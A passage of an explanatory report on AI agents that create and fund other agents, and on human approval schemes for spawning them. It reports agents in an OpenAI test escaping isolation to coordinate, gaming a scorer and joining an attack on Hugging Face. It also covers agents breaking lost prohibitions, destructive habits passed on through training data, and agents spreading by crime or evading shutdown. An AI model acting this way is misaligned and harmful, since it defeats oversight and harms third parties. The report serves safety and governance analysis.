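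It is less clear who these defenders would be. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that when agents operate across many organisations, no single party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. Air and colleagues similarly write that "there is no single off switch" for copies that have left the machines they started on. Each owner can still turn off their own machine, but first has to know that a copy is there.

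### What growth costs

In the example, one copy would become about a billion after ninety days, but there would be nowhere to run that many. Ordinary malicious software costs almost nothing to run, whereas a large language model needs a lot of computation for every piece of output. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball calls this cost the only intrinsic limit on how far AI agents can multiply. People would have to create most of the other limits. An agent that can't steal computing power has to pay for it, so its reproduction number depends on its income.

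Qu and colleagues, a group from Singapore and Berkeley that includes the computer scientist Dawn Song, call such an agent "self-sovereign" and describe four levels. At the first, a human sponsor pays the bills and can stop the agent by cutting off its accounts. At the second, the agent's expected income covers the cost of running the model, outside tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. It still depends on one host, which can switch it off however much money it has. At the third, it buys new servers and copies itself onto them, so that no single host can shut it down. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own strategies and code when platforms change their rules or a source of income ends.

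An agent that breaks even can keep running, but to multiply it must also earn enough to pay for another copy. Two examples from Qu and colleagues give a rough sense of the scale. One developer reported that an agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Separately, the Chinese company MiniMax reported that its M2.5 model could run for about a dollar an hour. An agent with those earnings and costs would spend $168 a week and keep $32, so it would need more than five weeks to save one week's running costs for a second copy. That is far slower than doubling every three days, and the estimate assumes that the second copy could sell another 2,000 blog posts a week as easily as the first.

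Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects, leading agents completed about 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. That result dates from 2025, and current agents would probably do better. But few tests measure costs as well as income, and an agent can finish a job and still lose money on it. Qu and colleagues argue that a narrow line of work would be enough to support an agent, even if it were profitable only some of the time.

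Ball expects competition to keep income from legal work low. If many agents offer the same services on freelance platforms, they will bid prices down until each earns little more than its running costs. An agent that just covers its costs can't afford a copy, so a population that relied on such work would tend to stop growing by itself. Ball thinks crime would pay better and expects many agents to turn to it, including blackmail based on compromising information they find in large collections of personal data.

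In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR had already considered crime as one way AI agents might support themselves after someone stole or released a capable model's weights. One such crime was business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. METR calculated that agents with 5% of the existing market for this fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If each agent cost a dollar an hour to run, every $100 million would keep about 11,000 of them running all year. METR found no decisive barrier to a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

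The 5% is an assumption, however, and the weakest part of the calculation. The agents would have to compete with experienced human criminals, get the money out through banks that would be looking for them, and spend it on processors. The models that AISI tested in 2025 couldn't pass a simulated bank identity check and had trouble with long tasks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, whereas autonomous replication was thought to require weeks of work. Models have since improved a great deal at long tasks, so METR's argument now depends less on whether an agent could do the work than on whether banks, computing companies and police could keep it from making a profit.

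METR also doubted that the authorities could shut down such a population, because the agents could spread across many small, hidden clusters of processors. Ball makes the same argument about agents that divide themselves among dozens of cloud companies.

Some projects have already given agents money of their own. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to pay their costs and produce successors. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), some of these agents have survived under market pressure and others have gone extinct. The project uses secure hardware that can store an agent's keys so that even the person who deployed it can't extract them. Qu and colleagues are less impressed with such projects, because most depend on a single source of income, usually a joke cryptocurrency, and one platform can end that income by changing its rules.

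A wallet doesn't protect an agent from being switched off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, argues that a wallet lets an agent make payments without human approval but leaves it just as dependent on the people who run its servers. Qu and colleagues would agree about agents at their second level, but they differ from the survey on how easily an agent could get beyond that level. They argue that central control by cloud companies or governments would make self-sovereign agents rarer but could not rule them out.

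If controls keep R, the average number of new agents each agent creates, below 1, each line of agents dies out, even if new lines keep appearing. Qu and colleagues reply that even a few agents could do serious damage, as early computer viruses did. That is true, but it is a different danger from unlimited growth.

People might also start new lines of agents. Ball considers the arrival of self-sufficient agents inevitable and has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release them. A developer with a commercial motive would have more reason to keep some control. Qu and colleagues think the first versions will probably share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their profits. If the wallet is shared, the developer can stop the agents from multiplying by taking the money out.

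Ball doesn't estimate how many self-sovereign agents there will be. There may be few or there could be a vast number, depending on how profitable operating alone turns out to be.

### How many agents people have deployed

The agents that companies run on purpose are much easier to count, though the counts vary with the definition. The market research company IDC estimated that 28.6 million agents were active worldwide in 2025 and forecast 79.4 million for 2026 and 2.2 billion for 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*. These figures use daily active agents, a measure proposed by Baidu's founder Robin Li that is meant to count agents that do work on a given day. An earlier forecast by IDC (2025) expected more than a billion agents by 2029 and included everything from assistants built into office software to agents that companies design for themselves.

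Microsoft's figures are the best recent check because they come from a register instead of a forecast. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reported in July that Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing AI agents, had nearly 40 million agents registered two months after its launch. By October it had more than 50 million, up 30% in a quarter, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. This one company's register held almost two thirds as many agents as IDC expected worldwide. But a registered agent may sit idle for weeks, and some of the increase probably came from customers registering agents they already had.

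TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives 4.95 million active agents in China in 2026, only about 6% of IDC's world total. That seems low for a country with such a large AI industry, so the two counts probably use different definitions. The safest conclusion is that people have deployed tens of millions of agents and that the number is more than doubling every year. Microsoft's figure of 30% growth a quarter implies a doubling time of about eight months, as does IDC's forecast for 2026.

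This growth doesn't show the reproduction number, R, because the totals don't separate agents that people set up from agents that other agents created. The totals may also leave out a sub-agent that exists for only two minutes. If a company deploys a thousand agents that can't create other agents, the total rises by a thousand while R remains zero.

Cost limits these populations too. An IDC survey described in IT-Online's *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029* (2026) found that 95.4% of enterprises had deployed agents, in an average of 11 workflows in regular use, and spent close to $118,000 a month on running the models. One in five had their agent bills rise without an announced price increase, and IDC expects that share to reach 55% by the end of 2027. A company with too many agents will eventually notice from its bills, but agents working fast can create many more before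 the next bill arrives.

### What 1,200 agents did together

A large population can also do things that its members could not do alone. The clearest evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but some found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

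Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for ways to trick the automatic scorer. Later arrivals could build on earlier agents' work. About ten hours after one agent set up the main message board, another agent with the same task found it. The first agent gave the newcomer a file of its research, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. METR randomly sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to this coordinator.

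The group could also run experiments that an agent on its own would have had no reason to run. Some agents deliberately risked ruining their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. Other agents set up automatic signals to send information about the scorer back to the board after they had submitted their work and stopped running. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

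However, by 13 July, the end of the period METR studied, the agents had not reached their main goal of finding a general way to trick the scorer. METR was unsure how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction. The investigators relied heavily on AI models to read the enormous number of records, so many of the detailed counts are approximate.

The agents did all this without replicating. OpenAI had launched them, and as Ball points out, they did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computing power. The group grew by recruiting agents that already existed. More than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message, and OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, which gave the group more agents to recruit. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. A rule requiring human approval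 for each new agent would not have prevented this, because people had started every agent, and approving an agent's creation does not settle which other agents it may work with.

Because the weights never left OpenAI's computers, the company could still have stopped all the agents by cutting the power. Many of the runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified in the attack. METR could not find out why. Activity then dropped sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that helped the agents trick the scorer.

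## How faults and goals pass from one generation to the next

When agents create other agents, they write the new agents' instructions, so a mistake in an early agent's instructions can reach every agent descended from it. If a person instead writes the instructions for each of a hundred agents, a mistake in one agent's instructions affects only that agent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical 3% chance of losing what the user wanted at each handoff. The chance of losing it at some point is then about 14% after five handoffs and 26% after ten (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

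The effect of the same figure depends heavily on the shape of the population. If an agent starts two sub-agents, each of those starts two more, and so on for six generations, the resulting tree has 126 sub-agents. On average, about 18 of them would be working from faulty instructions, compared with about 4 if a person had briefed all 126 directly. The errors cluster because a fault in one first-generation agent passes to all 62 of its descendants. Most trees would therefore have fewer faulty agents than the average, and a few would have many more. These estimates assume that no later agent notices a fault and repairs it.

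Faults can also pass down a chain without instructions, through the data that one model generates to train another, through selection among copies that spread at different rates, and through a model's work on its own successor. Researchers have measured the loss of instructions and the transfer through training data, at least over one or a few steps. The concerns about selection and successor models depend much more on inference.

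### How instructions lose their limits

When agents summarise and reword a message for one another, small misreadings can add up until its meaning changes. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this semantic drift.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how errors pass from one document to the next in simulated companies, using ten different models. In one test, a finance manager said in a meeting that they were personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. One document summarised the meeting, others recorded the deal in the customer database and the sales forecast, and an agent then emailed the customer. The first summary misstated how tentative the manager's support was in 137 of 146 cases, but in only 3 did it misstate whether the company had approved the discount. The next document, the database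 record, got the approval wrong in 43 of 150. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email gave the customer false information about whether anyone had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Losing a qualification early on seems to have made false statements more likely later.

Many of the errors went no further. Later steps caught 60 of 96 handoff errors before they reached the customer.

In a second test, an agent passed a request to a specialist agent that could read confidential personnel records. In 70 of 90 runs, the person asking received information they had no right to see. The specialist had a way to check what that person was allowed to know but never used it for this purpose. When the researchers changed the system to send the person's permissions with the request, nothing leaked in 20 runs, although they tried this fix with only one model. People had set up all the agents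 in these tests, so no agent created another, but the handoffs were otherwise much like those between an agent and its sub-agents.

Prohibitions are probably easier to lose than goals, because a summary of a job can make sense without the prohibitions. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software but must wait for a manager's approval before restoring it. The summary of the job mentions the faulty software and the version to restore but not the approval, and the agent goes ahead without it.

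Ying and colleagues tested how much such omissions matter in 1,800 trials with five models. In four kinds of work, agents whose summaries left out the limits broke them in 87% of runs when a forbidden action was available. Agents whose summaries kept the limits never broke them. The researchers removed the limits on purpose while shortening a single agent's history, and no agent passed a job to another. The 87% therefore suggests what a sub-agent might do if it were never told of a rule, but not how often its parent would leave the rule out.

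A sub-agent can also receive a rule intact and still be unable to apply it. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, points out that a sub-agent may lack the information that a rule refers to. For example, an agent that manages investments may have to keep within a client's tolerance for risk, but a sub-agent that receives only a trading tool cannot know what that tolerance is.

Sometimes a sub-agent follows its instructions too closely. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift, in which an agent pursues one part of a job instead of the job's overall purpose. An agent assigned to check answers, for example, may reject ones that are good enough because it puts too much weight on letting nothing doubtful through.

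Some influences weaken as they pass along a chain of agents. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coordinated set of social media comments shifted an agent's judgment of a case, and the agent then passed its conclusion on. When later agents did not see the comments themselves, the shift shrank by 54% over two handoffs. The later agents seem to have drifted back towards the view they would have formed from the evidence alone. This drift can weaken a biased opinion, but it may not restore a missing rule, because a sub-agent that never received a prohibition has no rule to return to unless its training happens to supply the same one.

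### Traits that pass through training data

People can read the instructions that one agent gives another, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait through data in which a reader would find no sign of it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

The basic experiment starts with two copies of one model. Cloud and colleagues give the first copy, the teacher, a trait, for instance by telling it that it loves owls. They then ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. Next, they fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. A control student trains on numbers from a model without the trait. The student names the teacher's favourite animal more often than the control does, although its training data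 never mentioned animals. They also found the effect when the data were computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the main result and tested new traits. In the most striking case, a Qwen student model trained on 10,000 lists of numbers from a biased teacher mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers to questions about politicians, against 0.06% for the control. Software did barely better than chance at telling a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones, so a filter would have had little to detect.

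The effect was far from universal. Student models whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait.

Subliminal learning also depends on how the student trains. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on instead of the original weights. In their tests, it disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. It also usually faded when the student's standing instructions changed. One student that had acquired a liking for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% for the original model.

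In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they adjusted all the weights of a small model, so transfer does not require LoRA. But Nief and colleagues' results suggest that a trait could fail to pass for fairly trivial reasons.

#### Whether teacher and student must be the same model

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same model. The teacher is that model with some of its weights slightly changed. Training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output nudges the student's weights in the same direction, so it picks up the liking for owls along with the numbers. In a model with a different history, the same nudge would have some other effect. If this always held, a developer could avoid inherited traits by using a different model as the teacher.

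Early evidence supported this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated open-weight models, and found that none did in either direction. For example, Qwen students of an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original Qwen model.

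In October 2026 Tang and colleagues showed that the condition is not strict. They used families of small models that differ in known ways, such as their starting weights or the order of their training data, and found some transfer in every combination, though it was usually much weaker when teacher and student differed. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point.

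The gap closed with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. Those probabilities convey far more than the text alone. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. According to Tang and colleagues, developers increasingly use this method, so it may matter more for real successor models than the number lists do. Most of the models in the study were tiny by current standards, and nearly all the traits were preferences for animals.

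#### Inherited habits in agents

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether an unsafe habit of deleting things passes from a teacher model to its students. They trained the teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as producing reports. They threw out every plan that mentioned deleting, wiping or anything similar and trained the students on the rest.

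The students then faced ambiguous jobs, such as dealing with an account that had broken a service's rules. They chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from training on short, blunt plans, which made students quicker to act regardless of the teacher's habit. In a fairer test, the agents could look around before acting, and their decisions were carried out. The students permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of these runs, compared with 11.2% for students whose teacher had learned the same jobs with reversible actions and 6.4% for the original model.

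The 35.5% is an average of three training runs that varied widely, at 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. Better filtering did not seem to help. When Dang and colleagues had another model inspect the filtered plans, it removed only 1 of 1,200, and the habit still passed to the student. They suspect that the filter may even have helped pass the habit on, because the jobs for which no plans survived were a clue to what the teacher tended to do.

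The students mostly avoided destructive actions when their instructions explicitly forbade them, but the inherited habit appeared when the instructions did not mention destruction. In a long chain, losing prohibitions and inheriting habits could therefore make each other worse, although Dang and colleagues did not test this.

Testing a student for one known fault may also be too narrow. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and found that related ones pass on in clusters, so a student may pick up a trait related to the one its developer is looking for.

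### Selection among copies

When copies of an agent differ and pass their differences on, those that spread faster make up a growing share of the population. Identical copies have no inherited advantage over one another.

An instruction can spread through a population of agents even if it only slightly increases how many copies each agent makes. Suppose that 99 of every 100 agents create 1.1 copies each on average, and that the hundredth has a line in its notes that raises its average to 1.3. If its copies inherit the line, its descendants will outnumber all the others after 28 generations. Nobody has to intend this, and the line doesn't have to be useful to anyone. It might lead the agent to hide from the company that hosts it or to ignore a request to stop.

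*Personality self-replicators* argues that agents that copy only their text files are well suited to evolving. Such an agent changes its files whenever it adds to its notes, and most changes leave it working. Over time, the post argues, these agents would probably become better at surviving and spreading, and more inclined to do so, within the limits of the models they run on. Agents that copy their weights usually copy them unchanged, so there would be less variation for selection to act on unless the copies also retrained themselves.

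This argument is based on how evolution works, not on measurements. The self-modifying agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine and the self-funding agents of Spore.fun already go through parts of the process. But researchers decide what counts as success in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so its selection favours agents that are good at programming. Neither project is evidence that agents evolving without human direction develop a stronger tendency to spread.

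Selection can also work in people's favour. If operators reliably find and delete agents that misbehave, well-behaved agents will make up more of the population. But if they find only the conspicuous ones, they will select for agents that are hard to notice.

### Flawed models that help build their successors

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* reported Anthropic's view that each version of Claude could eventually build the next one without human involvement. A flawed model in that position could pass on its flaw by writing training examples that carry it, as in the experiments on subliminal learning, by grading the new model's answers during training, or by writing the tests that the new model has to pass.

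Marking is the most worrying of these because it could make a flaw worse. A model that tends to exaggerate how well its work has gone may give the highest marks to a new model's reports when they exaggerate in the same way, and training would then strengthen the habit. If it also writes the tests, it may not include any that check for exaggeration. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments above don't measure it.

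In one of Dang and colleagues' smaller tests, the trait was a preference for a particular command for changing file permissions. The teacher used it first in 100% of tasks, its student in 30%, and the original model in 5%, so the student inherited about a quarter of the teacher's excess over the original model. As a rough projection, if each later generation inherited the same share from its own teacher, the next student would be about 7 percentage points above the original model and the one after that less than 2. A trait passed on this weakly would fade within a few generations unless something in each round of training strengthened it again.

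These figures come from only 20 tasks. Dang and colleagues tested one generation, so the later steps are an extrapolation. In two other pairings the student inherited about half the excess, and in one it inherited none.

Faults can build up over many generations in at least one other way. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) contrasts subliminal learning, which involves a single round of training, with model collapse, in which models get worse over repeated rounds of training on model-generated data. But model collapse is a loss of quality, so it doesn't follow that a harmful goal would also grow from one generation to the next.

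### Why an agent may be unable to vouch for its successor

A careful AI system might try to prevent all this by checking a successor before building it. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty with mathematical proof, the most rigorous form of checking. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn. The announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes this as "a repeating pattern". They named these tiling agents, after tiles that repeat across a floor.

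The problem arises in five steps:

1. Agent A acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. It does its proofs in a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of reasoning.
2. A considers building agent B, which follows the same rule and uses the same formal system. B will face situations that A can't foresee, so A can't check B's actions one by one.
3. A needs a general argument instead. B will act only if it has proved that the action is safe, and whatever the system proves is true, so everything B does will be safe.
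4. To use this argument, A has to prove that whatever the system proves is true, and it has to do so within that same system.
5. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this about every P could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods.

A therefore cannot approve B, even though B reasons exactly as A does. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle. A could approve a successor that used a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

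*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can consider its successor very likely to be right without proving that it always is. Armstrong did not show that these agents would approve successors like themselves, but *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. It uses versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation.

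Today's AI systems do not prove that a sub-agent is safe before starting one, so the obstacle has never stopped them from doing so. It matters more for the hope that a perfectly reliable first agent could guarantee that all its descendants are reliable. A person reviewing a successor from outside can avoid the obstacle by using stronger assumptions than the agent's own, but would still have to understand what the successor will do.

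### Whether an AI would have reason not to build successors

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the difficulty of trusting a successor. He argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people. If the two have different goals, they will compete for resources, and the more capable one will probably win. An AI that understands this and can't control a successor's goals has good reason not to build one.

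An AI would not solve the problem by giving its successor the same training objective, because AI systems often learn goals that differ from the ones they were trained on. Salib cites an AI that was rewarded for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, and it would see its successor as a failure if the same rewards led the successor to value casting metal instead.

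Salib thinks it is easiest to recognise the danger of a misaligned successor, harder to build a more capable AI, and hardest to align one. If AI systems acquire these abilities in that order, they will see the danger before they can do anything about it. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Salib also thinks AI systems could cooperate to keep to such a pause more easily than people can, for example by showing each other their code.

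The argument applies only to an AI with fairly stable goals of its own and enough foresight to protect them. Salib accepts that people could use systems without these qualities to improve AI and calls this a serious danger, but leaves it outside the argument. Much of the current use of AI to improve AI falls under that exclusion. People assign Claude to write code for later versions of Claude, and it does so whether or not it has any interests at stake. Anthropic told Axios that it expects progress to speed up. Salib could reply that the models have had no say in this, but if so, their reasons for caution give people little protection.

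The argument is also weaker for the most common kinds of creation. An agent that starts a sub-agent on the same model, or makes an exact copy of itself, is not creating a mind with unknown goals. Salib replies that copies can still be rivals. If an AI's goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, a copy's goal will be to maximise the metal that the copy bends. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common because training rewards a system for what it does itself.

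The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test cooperated, and some risked their own tasks to help the others. This is evidence against the idea that rivalry between copies would keep their numbers down. The agents may have cooperated because it usually helped them, and agents with more at stake might behave differently, but it would be unwise to rely on rivalry as a limit.

Experiments on subliminal learning raise a further difficulty for Salib's 2024 argument, which predates them. Traits passed from teacher to student although nobody had located them in the weights, whereas Salib argues that an AI could give a successor its own goals only if it could first find and interpret them among billions of parameters. The traits were simple preferences and habits, and they passed on unreliably, so an AI could not yet count on this method to preserve everything it cared about. If the method became reliable,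 an AI with harmful goals would lose its reason to avoid creating successors, because it could expect them to share its goals.

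## What a human would approve at each generation, and whether review can keep up

A person who checks each new agent before it starts can catch faults that its parent would otherwise pass on. This works only if the person has time to read the approval request and the request contains enough information to judge the agent.

### What one request should contain

Suppose that a company asks an agent to search several years of supplier invoices for overcharging. The agent proposes to divide the work among three sub-agents, one for each region. If every creation needs its own approval, the agent must send a person three requests and wait for the answers. One of them might look like this:

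| Item | Example | What the reviewer can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find northern invoices that exceed the contract price. Do not contact suppliers. | Whether the work belongs to the original job and keeps its limits |
| Model | The same model as the parent | Whether anyone has tested it for this kind of work |
| Permissions | Read invoices and contracts | Whether the agent needs everything it would receive |
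| Place of running | The company's own server | Whether the company could switch it off |
| Number | One agent, which may start no others | How far the population could grow |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today | Whether it could outlive the job |

The reviewer should see the new agent's full instructions next to the job the company originally assigned. A summary written by the parent agent is a poor substitute, because a parent that has lost track of a prohibition will probably leave it out of the summary too.

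The best time to compare a sub-agent's task with the user's request is when the sub-agent is created. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that once a sub-agent has started, its parent's instruction appears where a user's request normally would, so every task looks as if a person had authorised it. Anthropic's software therefore checks a task when one agent hands it to another. The software also checks the sub-agent's actions before the results go back, in case hidden instructions in a web page or file have misled the sub-agent.

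A request can cover all six items and still give the reviewer very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. Such prompts show a command instead of its effect. Someone who approves a routine-looking setup script also approves whatever code is inside it. A request to "start one agent with the standard tools" would have the same weakness unless it listed what those tools can access.

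*AESP* (Jian Sheng Wang, 2026) describes software for agents that spend money. Each sub-agent can start only after the human owner has signed a certificate listing its abilities, spending limit and expiry date. The owner also sees the whole line of agents above the new one, which can be at most five levels deep. The sub-agent's budget comes out of its parent's, which prevents the doubling of allowances in Zhu and Wang's example. The certificate doesn't list the agent's purpose or model, probably because the software is meant to control spending.

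### Refusals, records and self-approval

The person who assigned the job is usually the right one to decide whether to approve a new agent, but someone else may need a say if the agent would use their data or machines. Reviewers also need options besides approving or rejecting a request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some tools let people edit a request before they approve it. A reviewer could then remove access to a payment system and approve the rest.

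A refusal should apply to what the agent is trying to do as well as to the specific request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes a practitioner who refused several requests and then saw the agent continue by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit they had tried to set. Similarly, an agent that is refused a sub-agent with access to email might ask for one that can post on a website.

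Reviewers need to keep control over an agent after they approve it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that they be able to stop the agent, withdraw its access and undo its actions where possible.

The record should include the exact request, the decision, who made it and when. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that the software should carry out exactly what the person approved. It considers a click in a chat program such as Slack inadequate for high-risk decisions, because people can edit or delete the message later and it may not show whether the approver had the authority to decide. Many developers keep no such record. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

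An agent should not approve its own descendants, however well it knows the job. If its instructions have lost a rule, it will judge the new agent by the same faulty instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that self-approval would return the decision to the group of agents the check is meant to control. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend themselves, guards against a related problem, in which an agent widens its own permissions and passes them on. It keeps the human's original permission where no agent can rewrite it, and rejects any request for a child with wider permissions than its parent.

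An agent with sound instructions may still judge other agents poorly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a Google DeepMind framework, notes that an agent can be good at its own task without knowing enough to tell whether another agent is capable or trustworthy, and suggests that such an agent consult an outside verifier. If the verifier is also an AI system, its approval would not meet the Beijing statement's requirement for explicit human approval, though it could still help a person decide.

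### Three ways to approve 120 agents

If each agent in the invoice job divides its work among three new agents, and this continues for four generations, the result is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 new agents. A person could approve them one by one, one generation at a time, or all at once through an advance mandate.

| Design | Decisions | Time at two minutes each | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer no longer sees |
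|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each creation | 120 | 4 hours | Every agent's instructions and permissions | Nothing in the individual requests |
| Each generation | 4 | 8 minutes | A batch of up to 81 requests, and how the previous generation is doing | Most of the individual requests |
| Advance mandate | 1 | 2 minutes | The limits that will apply to all the agents | Every actual request, and any problem that appears after the work starts |

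The eight-minute total for approval by generation is misleading because the last generation has 81 agents, so a two-minute decision leaves about a second and a half for each. In practice the reviewer would read a summary or a sample. If one of the 81 requests is for access the agent shouldn't have, a reviewer who reads ten at random has only a 12% chance of seeing it. Software could help by grouping identical requests and showing only the unusual ones. That would work well for a single odd request but badly for an inherited mistake, which might appear in all 81 and look normal.

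Approving each generation separately lets the reviewer look at what the first three agents have done before allowing them to create nine more. An advance mandate has no such pause, so if the first three agents misread the contracts, all 120 may exist before anyone notices.

A reviewer who approves each creation sees the most, but spends most of their time on the agents that matter least. Each first-generation agent leads to 39 others, so a mistaken approval at that stage can affect 40 agents. Fourth-generation agents have no descendants, but they account for 81 of the 120 decisions, or two hours and 42 minutes of reading.

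A sensible compromise would be to review the first three agents individually and give each of them a mandate covering its descendants. The reviewer would make three decisions and still read the instructions that all the others derive from. This review would catch a rule lost at the first handoff but not one lost at the third.

The limits in a mandate need to be set carefully because small changes greatly affect how many agents it allows. If each agent may have three children (a fan-out of three) and there may be four generations (a spawn depth of four), the mandate allows 120 agents. Raising the fan-out to four allows 340, and adding a fifth generation instead allows 363. A mandate should therefore also state the total, which is easier to understand than the fan-out and depth.

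### The case for permission in advance

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, makes the most detailed case for advance mandates. It proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which combines an official register of AI agents with contracts that software can read and apply. Before a registered agent acts, the software checks the action against these contracts, then allows it, blocks it, refers it to a central system or sends it to a person.

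The responsible person decides beforehand whether an agent may create others, for what purpose, how many, how many generations deep, and on which models and machines. When an agent creates another, the software registers the new agent under its creator and gives it a credential that expires, with permissions no wider than the creator's. For especially sensitive creations, the person's mandate can still require separate approval from one or more parties.

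*Law at the Speed of AI* compares this to setting in advance the prices at which a computer may buy and sell shares. The trades happen too fast for anyone to approve, but they still follow from a person's decision, so it is fair to hold that person responsible.

It also draws on an old legal rule about human agents, such as a person appointed by a business owner to negotiate a sale. That person may not pass the job to somebody else without the owner's express or implied consent, except for purely mechanical tasks. The rule protects the owner's choice of whose judgement to rely on. It does not apply directly to an AI agent, which is not an agent in the legal sense. But its purpose arguably matters more for AI, because a person might appoint one unsuitable deputy, while an AI agent can create hundreds before its owner checks. Under AULA, the owner gives consent in the mandate, before any sub-agent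 exists.

An owner can find out about a particular human deputy before agreeing to them, but signing a mandate means agreeing in advance to any agent that falls within its limits.

#### Questions that still reach a person

A mandate cannot settle everything, so agents will still refer some decisions to a person, and they will refer more as their number grows. If the original invoice agent and its 120 descendants each raised one question an hour, and each answer took two minutes, one person would need about four hours to answer an hour's questions.

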